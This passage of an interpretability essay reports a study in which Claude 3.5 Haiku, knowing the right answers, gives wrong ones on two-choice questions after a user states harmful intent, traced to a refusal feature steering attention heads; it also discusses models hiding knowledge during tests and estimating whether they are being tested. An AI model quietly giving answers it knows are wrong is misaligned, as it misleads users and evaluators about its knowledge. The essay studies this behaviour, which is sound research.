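A small study at Anthropic shows what each kind of evidence can contribute to one explanation. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they began each question with a statement suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

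With two possible answers, the expected score for guessing is 50%. A model that deliberately chose the wrong answer every time would score close to zero, so the figure already suggests that something interferes with the choice rather than simply reversing it.

The researchers first tested whether the threat of harm changed what Haiku represents as true. They used a feature from a learned dictionary that normally responds to the correct answer. If the threat had changed what Haiku represents as true, this feature should have responded to the wrong answer instead. It became weaker but still favoured the correct answer in 93% of cases, so Haiku usually has the right answer available when it gives the wrong one.

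This result cannot explain the error. The model might select the right answer and then reverse it in a late layer, or it might never select it. To find out which, the researchers examined the attention heads that normally bring the chosen answer forward. These heads attended more to the correct answer on plain questions, but often attended to the wrong one under harm pressure, so the error starts before any late reversal could occur.

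The next step was to find out what disturbs the heads. Query features describe what the head is looking for, and key features describe what each possible target contains. Leaving out terms that the features do not capture, the attention score for a target is

score = Σ (activation of query feature i) · (activation of key feature j) · (interaction between i and j), over all pairs i, j

Normally, a query feature for needing an answer interacts positively with the key feature for the correct answer. This still happens under harm pressure, but another query feature, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect", also becomes active. On ordinary text, that feature responds where the model identifies a harmful request and offers an alternative. It interacts negatively with key features that detect harm, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Its interaction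 with the correct-answer features was negligible, so it wasn't suppressing them directly.

This can distort the head's output if, for example, the correct answer looks more harmful than the wrong one because it is the information a malicious user would need.

| Condition | Invented score, correct answer | Invented score, wrong answer | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 5 | 3 | 100% |
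| Harmful intent stated | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 48.1% |
| Refusal feature suppressed | 5 | 3 | 93% |
| Harm feature strengthened on the wrong answer | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 81% |
| Harm feature weakened on the correct answer | 5 − 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Not consistently restored |

Suppressing the one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the effect acts through those heads. Making the wrong answer look more harmful also helped, and there would be little reason to try that without knowing the mechanism.

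The last row is a problem for the account because making the correct answer look less harmful should have helped, but did not do so reliably. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, so that weakening one of them changes little. They also found that the part of the activations their dictionary does not capture interacts with the refusal feature in ways they do not yet understand.

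Concept-level evidence showed that Haiku still represented the right answer. Attention tracing ruled out a late reversal and identified the refusal feature as the source of the interference. That feature was named from the texts that activate it, which is also concept-level evidence, and steering tested the result. Using an ordinary refusal direction might have restored the accuracy without any tracing, though the study did not make that comparison. That approach would not have shown that the correct-answer feature was largely intact, or that the model was comparing how harmful the two answers looked.

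The correct-answer feature might be enough for a safety team that wants to know whether a model is hiding dangerous knowledge during a test. The mechanism is more useful for finding related behaviour. When the researchers looked for other features that interact negatively with the refusal feature in these heads, they found one for users listing medical symptoms. Haiku tends to send these users to a doctor instead of offering a diagnosis. The researchers saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one. These results are preliminary and come from one small model, and the researchers have not established how much other withholding works this way.

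### What belief-state research offers

Simplex, which Shai and Riechers founded, aims to build a rigorous foundation for AI safety. In Filan's interview, Riechers says that computational mechanics helps researchers ask better questions, such as what people mean when they say that a model has a "world model", but that it is not the answer to all of interpretability and safety. Shai and Riechers also hope to predict how models will behave, and to explain why some of the quantities that other researchers probe for are linear and others are not.

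Belief-state interpretability's clearest success in predicting behaviour so far is the experiment with biased coins, where the theory showed that an apparent flaw was the best response to the training data. This matters for safety because investigators often have to decide whether odd behaviour is a fault. But the experiments on coins, Mess3, RRXOR and factored processes involve no deception, refusal or other unwanted behaviour.

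Belief-state theory could provide a standard for how strongly a model should suspect that it is being tested. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to being in a test, then reads a detail that is six times as likely in tests as in real use. The odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, so the probability should now be 40%. A steering vector can lower the suspicion, but it doesn't provide this standard. With a belief state, researchers could check whether a readout rises by the right amount, and whether the model's behaviour depends on that amount or only on whether a test seems more likely than not. To do this on a real model, they would need to know how common tests and such details are in its training data.

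They would also need a theory that covers more than prediction. The base version of Haiku, which had been trained only to predict text, answered all 129 questions correctly even when the user stated a harmful intent. The withholding appeared only after further training, and Goel and colleagues do not know whether that training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.
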